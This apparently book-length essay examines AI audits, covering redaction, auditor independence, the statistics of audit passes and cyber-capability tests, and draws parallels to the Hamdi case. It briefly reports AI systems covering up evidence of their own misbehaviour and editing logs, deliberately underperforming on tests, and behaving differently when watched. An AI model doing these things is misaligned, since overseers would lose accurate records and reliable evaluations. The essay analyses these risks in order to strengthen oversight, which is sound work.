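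Auditors can find weaknesses in a short visit. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported comparable results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee. Showing that no serious weakness remains takes much longer, and Apollo's four claims require something closer to that. On 4 December EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

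Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. For the pilot that produced its report covering February and March 2026, METR offered participating companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement. This may have persuaded nervous companies to take part, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether an absent company was never invited, refused, or left after seeing a draft. By contrast, the government's refusal to produce its files in Hamdi was on the public docket within days.

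### How much honesty an audit assumes

Access varies so much that readers can infer very little from the word "audited". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor assumes less at the higher levels and examines the whole organisation.

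The scale wasn't designed for courts, but the evidence in Hamdi fits on it reasonably well.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible? | Nearest equivalent in Hamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | Everything | Yes | The Mobbs declaration |
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides | Yes, the best practice as of January 2026 | The sealed files that the government chose in 2004 |
| AAL-2 | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal | Doumar's order of August 2002 |
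| AAL-3 | Less than at AAL-2 | Not yet | None |
| AAL-4 | Not even that the company is free of serious deception | Not yet | None |

Doumar's order belongs around AAL-2 because it would have let him check Mobbs's summary against the original records. But he could not search the military's files himself, so he might not have noticed a missing interview.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2, since it covers incidents and practices across the company and gives the evaluators tools to investigate for themselves. The OpenAI pilots may examine their chosen subjects as deeply, but they cover less.

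Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-4 would be difficult because, to rule out serious deception, an auditor would have to be confident that the company wasn't hiding a model. A hidden model would need chips to run on. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips and its logs account for 97,000 of them. The other 3,000 might be broken or idle, or they might be training an undisclosed model. Better logs wouldn't settle this, because a company that would hide a model could also falsify a log. The auditor would need measurements that the company couldn't tamper with, and the company would have to accept outside equipment or software in its data centres.

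Some evidence is also too sensitive to hand over at any level. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it on site to a few members of the audit team under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and report only the result. Using an AI system would reduce the risk of leaks, but the auditor would then rely on another summary and have to test the AI that wrote it.

Even an honest company may have unreliable records. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems. An AI agent with broad access to a company's computers might be able to edit the records of its own behaviour, something Hamdi could not do to the military's notes of his interviews. Auditors investigating an incident should therefore check which people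 or AI systems could have altered the logs.

Audits of AI systems also go out of date, whereas the answer to whether Hamdi joined a Taliban unit in 2001 does not change. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the company changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors could review slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals and conduct another review after a new release or a serious incident. The need for repeated reviews is a good argument for keeping auditors inside the company, as Anthropic has proposed, instead of inviting them in for a few weeks before each release.

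Auditors may also lack a clear standard to apply. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Doumar had to guess at the military's criteria because they were secret, whereas an AI auditor with every file in the company may find that adequate criteria don't exist.

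### A judge whom the government could not dismiss

American federal judges hold office for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. The appeals court could overturn Judge Doumar's orders in Hamdi, and the government could resist them, but neither could remove him for issuing them. The case eventually went back to him.

An AI auditor has no comparable protection. The company chooses the auditor, grants access and can withdraw it. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it was not meaningfully independent, had too few staff, and had no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

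On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges noted that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. METR's defenders could reply, probably correctly, that few people understand frontier models well enough to audit them and that most of those people know each other. This explains the conflict but doesn't remove it. Judges often know the lawyers who appear before them, and they are supposed to withdraw when the relationship is close. METR could apply the same rule to individual researchers, even if it can't avoid the ties altogether.

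METR has a policy of reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest. Disclosure helps less than usual when the evidence is secret, because a reader who learns that an auditor has friends at Anthropic can't read the transcripts to check the auditor's conclusions.

The complaint about staffing is easier to answer, at least in part. Six people can't follow the work of a company with thousands of employees, but auditors don't need to read everything if they can choose their own samples. METR's recent fundraising also suggests that it could hire more people. Doumar was one man, but lawyers on both sides told him what to look at, whereas METR's team has to work that out for itself.

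Gyges's point about authority is the strongest. He was writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and those terms address a different worry. Anthropic can't veto a report, so METR doesn't have to soften a finding to keep it from being suppressed, and Anthropic doesn't pay METR, so METR has no fee to lose. But METR could still lose the access it needs to write the next report.

METR's account of its pilot shows that this kind of pressure has some effect. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with companies influenced the pilot's design, including the silent exit option, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful auditors would leave out such a claim anyway, but it is unclear whether METR would have been equally strict with a flattering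 one. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour counts in its favour, but most readers cannot check how large the effect was.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily work, since bank supervisors also sit among the staff and read confidential records. But bank supervisors work for a public agency with legal powers, and the bank can't tell them to leave. Amodei seems to accept that a voluntary scheme isn't enough, because *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its proposed principles for legislation.

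Banking is also a warning, because supervisors with legal power over a bank can still come to see things the way the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. This can happen without corruption. Evaluators who eat lunch with an AI company's engineers every day will hear the company's reasons for each decision, but will hear much less often from the people a bad decision might hurt. Rotating staff every year or so would help, but evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

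### Choosing and paying auditors differently

When a company picks its own auditor, the result can be biased even if every auditor is honest. In the hypothetical audit, a model scored 48 per cent against a threshold of 50 per cent after the company discarded four tasks. Suppose five qualified auditors, each handling the doubtful tasks slightly differently, would put the score at 44, 47, 49, 52 and 54 per cent. A company that knows their habits can hire one of the first three and report, truthfully, that an independent auditor found the model below the threshold. If someone else assigned the auditor at random, there would be a two in five chance of a finding above the threshold. Over four such audits, the company would have about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding the two stricter auditors every time.

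Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence that this sort of change works. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran an experiment, published in 2013, that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

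The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered a great deal, and they would be harder to arrange at an AI company than at a factory chimney because a second team of auditors would need access to the same confidential material as the first. Still, the Gujarat auditors faced much the same temptation as an AI auditor whose client can hire someone else next year.

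Random assignment would be hard to introduce now because there are so few auditors. METR, for example, is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each subject would need its own pool, since sending specialists in computer monitoring to assess a biological weapons claim would do more harm than good, and some pools might contain only two auditors. Companies would also have to trust every organisation in the pool with their secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors, with certificates for particular specialties, which would help to build such pools.

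Pooled funding could start sooner. Each frontier developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and a board would hire the auditors. The board would have to be independent of the developers, because otherwise auditors would still depend on the companies they audit. Similarly, many bank supervisors already collect fees from banks and decide whom to send. Donations, which METR relies on, avoid payment by the companies but leave auditors dependent on a few donors, whose priorities may change.

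Brundage and colleagues also recommend standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for the most favourable terms, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an AI company and an auditor in either direction. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A waiting period matters because an evaluator who hopes to work for a company soon has a reason to be lenient with it. It also makes auditing less attractive to people who could earn far more at the companies, so audit organisations may have to pay more.

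None of these measures would stop a company from ending an auditor's access. Life tenure would be excessive for an auditor, but a contract could provide some of the same protection. It could run for a fixed term of, say, two years and let the company end it early only for serious misconduct, such as a leak. A company that ended the contract early would have to publish its reasons, and the auditor would keep the right to publish a final report on whatever the team had already seen.

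## What the public learns from a redacted audit

An auditor who works inside a company may learn a great deal but be unable to share most of it. The best example so far is METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors may improve them faster than outsiders can evaluate them. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusion but removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

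### What METR found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their effort equalled about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 28 person-weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and training compute. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they also saw test scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

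METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task, such as repairing a program so that it passes a set of tests, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was very uncertain about the figure and said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one. Most but not all of the team accepted the main conclusion.

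Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

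When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old pace would work at 1.2 times the old pace without the extra help from AI, so AI would have added 0.8 times the old pace. If the company were working at 1.3 times its old pace, AI would have added only about a quarter of the old pace. If it were working at three times its old pace, AI would have added 1.6 times the old pace. METR's estimate is compatible with all of these very different cases.

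METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. The staff it interviewed disagreed about the other explanations. One researcher thought hiring had probably mattered most, while another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, staff said Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly treated this as very loose evidence, since someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for the result.

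### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. In return, METR could say whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR did so at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

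Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but not what the missing evidence showed. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. Readers must trust the investigators' judgement on an unsettled scientific question, which is what Cotra objected to. METR seems to share her concern. Brinsa quotes it as saying that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

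METR could publish its alternative estimates for the benchmark analysis, so anyone can see that the 1.9 might have been 1.1 under a different assumption. The hidden evidence may depend just as much on how METR interpreted it, but readers can't check. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" is close to the benchmark figure, so perhaps the hidden evidence didn't change the estimate much. But strong evidence for 1.3 and equally strong evidence for 3 could also have cancelled each other out.

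Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland wrote to a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, had said much the same in November.

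This reason is stronger here than in most audits, because METR was studying how a company does AI research faster. A list of the jobs Anthropic had handed over to AI, with the time saved on each, would be useful to a competitor. Evidence about the size of the speed-up should be less useful to competitors than evidence about its causes, although learning that it was large might still lead them to spend more. A right to redact *any* non-public information covers both kinds equally. METR's later terms at Anthropic limit redactions to narrow categories, so the company would at least have to say which category a passage belonged to.

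White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. That is only mildly reassuring, since Anthropic isn't an independent check on an audit of itself. It also isn't obvious which conclusion the company would have preferred, because rapid progress is alarming for safety but appeals to investors.

### What readers learned anyway

METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude gave the public even less. METR did this work under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that nobody should think it had "audited" either model.

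By its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR could list what it had left out. Answering a reader's question on METR's behalf, Sato named some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report, none of which had affected METR's conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of its report, and METR discussed the redactions in the public version. In METR's joint assessment of four companies that spring, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

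The public has gained the right to be told that something has been withheld, but the withheld material has become more important. These changes are probably related. An auditor who sees little secret evidence can publish most of the reasons for its conclusions, while one with deep access will often find that its best reasons are secret. The share of evidence that a company redacts is therefore a poor measure of its openness, because a company could redact nothing by showing the auditor nothing confidential.

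METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly.

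Anthropic later showed METR a non-public supplement containing an internal review of the report, some monitoring results and the survey questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* used this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report. This omission matters because evidence can be sound even when there is no good reason to keep it secret. The wording of a staff survey, for example, seems unlikely to help a competitor build a better model.

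The August risk report is the best argument for having an outside reader despite the redactions. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

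The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out the doubt, and a reader could notice the omission only by comparing the two versions. Mobbs's two-page summary could have had the same fault, and no judge got to compare it with the interview notes.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check either judgement, but they now know that the company and its auditor differed over the threshold.

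Some of what the public missed had not been redacted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, a restriction METR had published. Many people will read only a one-sentence summary like this, so an auditor should put the most important qualification in the same sentence as the number.

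### How much a pass should reassure anyone

METR estimated a quantity, but in many audits the auditor only accepts or rejects a company's claim. How much an acceptance should reassure the public depends on how often the auditor would accept a false claim. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose that companies make 1,000 claims that their models lack a dangerous capability, and that 10 per cent of these claims are false. If an auditor wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 true claims, it passes 855 of them. If it catches 80 per cent of the 100 false claims, it passes the other 20. Of the 875 claims that pass, 20 are false, so a reader who sees that a claim passed knows there is about a 2.3 per cent chance that it is false.

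The general formula is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-w)}$$

where *p* is the share of claims that are false, *c* is the share of false claims that the auditor catches, and *w* is the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects.

| Auditor | False claims passed | True claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of false claims | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
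| Catches 20% of false claims | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Passes everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The weak auditor is barely better than no audit, although it rejects 65 claims and may look strict. An auditor that rejected claims at random would be useless, however many it rejected.

The public sees the word "passed" in every row. To know how much it means, people have to judge how good the auditor is, mostly from its evidence and reasoning. Suppose a reader thinks an auditor is equally likely to be one that catches 80 per cent of false claims or one that catches 20 per cent. The reader should then put the chance that a passed claim is false at about 5.5 per cent. Redactions that hide the quality of the work can therefore more than double the reader's doubt about a claim that a good auditor has passed.

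An auditor's published rejections help with this problem. METR's adverse review in May shows that METR doesn't pass everything, but readers can't learn much from one rejection about how many false claims it misses.

One harm of suppressing rejections is that readers cannot tell rejected claims from unaudited ones. If each claim goes to one auditor once, and the company simply hides failures, the published passes are as reliable as before, but readers still lose what the rejections would have told them. The good auditor in the example rejects 125 claims, 80 of them false, so a published rejection means a 64 per cent chance that the claim is false. Suppose companies hide those rejections and another 1,000 unaudited claims are in circulation, 10 per cent of them false. A reader would then see 1,125 claims without a result and could conclude only that about 16 per cent of them were false.

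A published pass is weaker evidence if a company can hide a rejection and try again. Suppose the company can go to a second auditor that is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes, and can publish only a pass. Each auditor still catches 80 per cent of the false claims it sees, but a false claim's chance of passing at least one audit rises from 20 to 36 per cent, and the chance that a published pass is wrong rises from 2.3 to 3.9 per cent. With up to five attempts, the chance that a published pass is wrong reaches about 7 per cent.

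A company could also get an adverse finding removed from a report while keeping the favourable parts. If this turned half of the good auditor's rejections into passes, the chance that a passed claim was false would rise to 6.4 per cent. METR's right to say that a conclusion depends on redacted evidence gives some protection, as does a rule that the company may not block publication. These numbers make the silent exit that METR once offered companies harder to defend, because it could hide a rejection.

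### What an audit could copy from a court

A court that reads secret evidence normally still publishes an opinion. The judges state the legal test, explain how they applied it and black out the classified details. Readers of *Parhat* can follow the reasoning without knowing which agency wrote which intelligence report, because the main fault was that the reports did not identify their sources. An auditor can easily do the same, publishing its question, its standard and each step of its argument, even where it has to describe some evidence in general terms.

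Courts also publish dissents. People understand the weaknesses of the Fourth Circuit's ruling in Hamdi largely because Motz set them out in dissent. METR disclosed that its team was divided, which is more than many organisations would do, but an auditor could go further and let the minority write its own page. A dissent is especially useful when the evidence is secret, because the dissenter is one of the few people who have read it and can make an informed objection.

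The sealed record is harder to copy in AI audits. When a trial judge relies on secret papers, a higher court can usually read them too and decide whether the judge made a mistake. AI audits have no such court, but a parliamentary committee has just tried to become a second reader. Its chair, Byrne (2026), had asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, and he wrote back the same day to request it on a confidential basis by 11 December.

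Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He is right to distinguish the two. Anthropic says it worries that other developers will learn how to go faster, but the legislators on the committee don't build AI models. Doumar's supporters made much the same point about the military's files. Anthropic could reasonably answer that politicians leak, that committee members change, and that few of them could judge a disputed analysis of training metrics.

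With a technical adviser, a committee could check whether the public version of METR's report fairly represents the full one, and whether each redaction fits the reason Anthropic gave. It wouldn't need to redo METR's analysis. In the invented example, a second reader as good as the first, making independent mistakes, would cut the chance of a false pass from 2.3 to about 0.5 per cent. Real readers of the same report would not be independent, though, because if METR never saw an important record, the committee wouldn't see it either.

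Courts and governments also eventually release some secrets. The United States automatically declassifies government records after 25 years, with exceptions. The Air Force's accident report in *Reynolds* became public about half a century after the crash, too late for the widows, but its release let people examine the government's claim of secrecy. An audit could set a much shorter period. If Anthropic is now making two years' progress in one, most of its methods from October 2026 should be out of date within a few years, and perhaps much sooner. The auditor could publish the full report after, say, 18 months, except for any passages the company justified keeping secret for longer.

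To guard against secret edits before the full report is released, the auditor could publish a cryptographic hash of the complete text on the first day. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file changes the code. When the full report came out, anyone could recalculate the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed. A matching hash wouldn't show that the report was right, but auditors who know that people will eventually read their reasons have good reason to be careful.

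### Rules for redaction

If release is delayed, someone must still decide what the company may remove in the meantime. In Parhat's case, the government wanted to keep a good deal of unclassified information from the public as well. The judges rejected its general claim that the information was sensitive and told it to explain why particular information needed protection. An AI company could meet the same requirement, if necessary by explaining its reasons to the auditor in private.

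The rules should also prohibit some reasons for redaction. American officials may not classify information to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. OpenAI's terms for Apollo similarly limit the redaction of unfavourable findings. A company can easily evade such a rule when a passage is both embarrassing and commercially useful, so the auditor, who has read it, should be free to say that the stated reason looks weak.

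Readers most need to know how much the evidence the company removed mattered. The auditor could publish two estimates, one based only on the public evidence and one based on all of it. If the public evidence indicated a 50% increase over the old rate and the full evidence a 100% increase, readers would know that half of the estimated acceleration depended on the removed evidence. They could then decide how far to trust the auditor about that half.

 

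An audit can also give ranges instead of exact figures. A company that won't reveal that it ran 412 experiments in a month may be willing to say it ran between 300 and 500, which is often precise enough for a reader to follow the argument. METR's difficulty in describing some redactions shows that this won't always work. In those cases, the auditor can still say which conclusion the hidden evidence supports and whether that conclusion would hold without it.

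### When the standard is secret as well

All of this assumes the public knows what the auditor was checking. Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the federal government set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before their wider release, with early access for the government. By early September it had not published the framework, so the public could not read its standards, its requirements for companies or how it would operate.

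On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations, including progressive and conservative groups, wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. But they thought the public was entitled to know the rules of a process that could restrict its access to an important technology, and that Congress needed to see those rules while writing its own. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers and help the large companies capture their regulator.

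Security reasons can justify withholding part of such a framework. A detailed test of a model's ability to break into computer networks may reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. An enemy could use an exact threshold to estimate how much help to expect from a model that had passed. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score counts as safe.

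The last of these arguments doesn't justify showing the framework to the large developers but not to the public, since the developers are the ones with models to train. The other two apply mainly to the test tasks and the precise thresholds. They aren't reasons to keep the public from knowing which kinds of harm the government tests for, who decides whether a model has passed, how a company can contest the decision, or how often the standard changes.

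Doumar had the same difficulty with the military's screening criteria. Because they were undisclosed, he could not tell what a finding that Hamdi "met" them meant. In the hypothetical audit, a model that scored 48 per cent would pass under a threshold of 50 and fail under a threshold of 45. If the government announced only whether a model had passed, and later secretly moved the threshold from 45 to 50, two models with the same score could get opposite results and the public could not tell. Publishing a hash of the secret criteria before each round of tests would at least reveal that they had changed. The government could then explain the change publicly, or privately to a congressional committee cleared to read the criteria.

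## Why dangerous capabilities cannot be checked from documents alone

Most of Judge Doumar's questions about Hamdi concerned past events. Interview notes, capture records and witnesses could have settled those questions, or at least narrowed them. The military also wanted to stop Hamdi from fighting in the future, but the courts mostly argued about what he had done.

A claim about dangerous capabilities is mainly a prediction. When a company says its model can't help anyone break into a hospital's network, it is predicting what will happen when skilled outsiders use the model, perhaps with better tools and far more computing power than the company's testers had. An auditor could read every transcript the company has, find them all genuine, and still not know what the model would do if someone tried harder.

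### From a threat to a conclusion

A capability test has six steps: threat, task, elicitation, scoring, threshold and inference. A mistake at any of them can spoil the conclusion.

The testers start by defining the threat, including who might do harm, to whom, and with what skills. An untrained student and a gang of experienced hackers need different things from a model, so advice that doesn't help the student might still save the gang a month of work.

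They then need a task that stands in for the threat, since they can't let a model attack a real hospital. Judging how difficult a task will be for a model is surprisingly hard. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, includes results for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges involving real software and hardware. Sol succeeded on 14 per cent of the challenges labelled easy, 15 per cent of the medium ones and 17 per cent of the hard ones. Someone who had seen only the result for the easy challenges would probably have expected Sol to do much worse on the hard ones.

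Elicitation can also change a result completely. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness (software that gives a model tools and keeps it working on a task) then closed the gap. The developer of a model that failed the first test could truthfully have published that result as evidence that its model couldn't break into the network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, because an attacker uses the model, the harness and the tools together.

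Testers also have to choose how to score the attempts. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average. The company could report a success rate of 30 per cent, or that the model completed 69 per cent of the attack on average, or that it had solved the task. The best choice depends on the threat. If an attacker can keep trying without anyone noticing, it matters most whether the model ever succeeds. If the first failure alerts the victim, the average matters more.

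The threshold is the point at which a score counts as dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Honest experts could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" target has to be.

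Finally, someone has to draw an inference from the results. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it stepped up the testing of its safeguards. It is sensible to take precautions when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out, because a company that waited for proof of danger could clear its model for release by testing it badly.

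### Why failure shows less than success

If a model breaks into a simulated network in a fair test, it can break into that network. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, refused, used a broken tool, received poor instructions, deliberately held back or been unlucky.

A careful tester can miss a dangerous capability by chance. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. A tester who makes 12 attempts has about a 54 per cent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

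Auditors can check several of the six steps by reading. A biologist can tell from a company's description of a threat whether the company has overlooked a likely attacker. Auditors can regrade a sample of transcripts and compare the threshold with last year's version. But a transcript records only what the testers tried. To find out what they missed, auditors have to run the model again and change something.

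The auditors don't have to repeat every test. The most useful ones to rerun are those the model nearly passed, refused, or didn't finish because a tool broke or the budget ran out. In the hypothetical audit, the model refused 15 biological tasks, and one more success would have put it at the company's threshold. The auditors could ask for a version of the model without its refusal training and give it each of those tasks several times. They should also add some tasks the company has never seen, in case the company's training raised or lowered the model's scores on the old ones.

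### The UK institute's hardest network

An outside body can also build its own test. AISI, which is part of a government department and doesn't sell models, designed a task, ran the attempts itself and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026).

Zero Energy is a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it had no weak route planted by the designers for models to find. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its defences. A model was told to take administrative control of the research part of the network and received no further help.

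| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage contrasted that time with the five months AISI had spent designing, building and securing the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares building a test with passing it, when the interesting comparison would be with human attackers.

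The two figures are still useful for planning audits. If the average cost was close to the median, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts cost about $2,000 in total. Rerunning a good test is cheap, at least in computing costs. Repeated attempts are cheap for attackers too, since 50 at the median price would cost $8,400. Building a hard enough test is the expensive part, and small audit organisations may need to share the tests they have.

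AISI also disclosed that an error in setting up the network gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the results as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. So even a perfect score shows only that the models could take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it, not that they could get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

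An auditor could not have found this error from a summary reporting 12 successes out of 12. Even the transcripts would not have been enough unless the auditor also knew how AISI had meant to set up the network.

Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it. AISI had switched off one set of protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

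The models also had no internet access or human help, which made the task harder. AISI thinks that better tools or a bigger budget could have improved the results, which it describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. That may matter more in practice, because a skilled criminal could step in whenever a model got stuck.

AISI also noted that, despite its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) or different prompting. Because all three models faced the same network, the test is good evidence that the two Astra models are much better at this than Sol, but weaker evidence that Sol can't do it.

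OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking, and AISI concluded that its own test results supported the rating. Those results bear mainly on the second part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, which covers new attacks on a hardened target. They are better confirmation than an auditor could have given by rereading OpenAI's tests, because a flaw in those tests would not have affected AISI's.

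The test was only partly independent of OpenAI. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI ran the attempts between 10 and 13 November on a version OpenAI had not yet released, with the cyber safeguards turned off. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards. Turning the safeguards off was the right way to measure what the model can do, since someone might find a way around them or steal the model. But AISI's result doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

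### When the model can tell who is asking

The notes of Hamdi's interrogations would have been the same whether Judge Doumar or a clerk read them, but an AI model can behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. The evidence an auditor collects may therefore not show how the model behaves with ordinary users.

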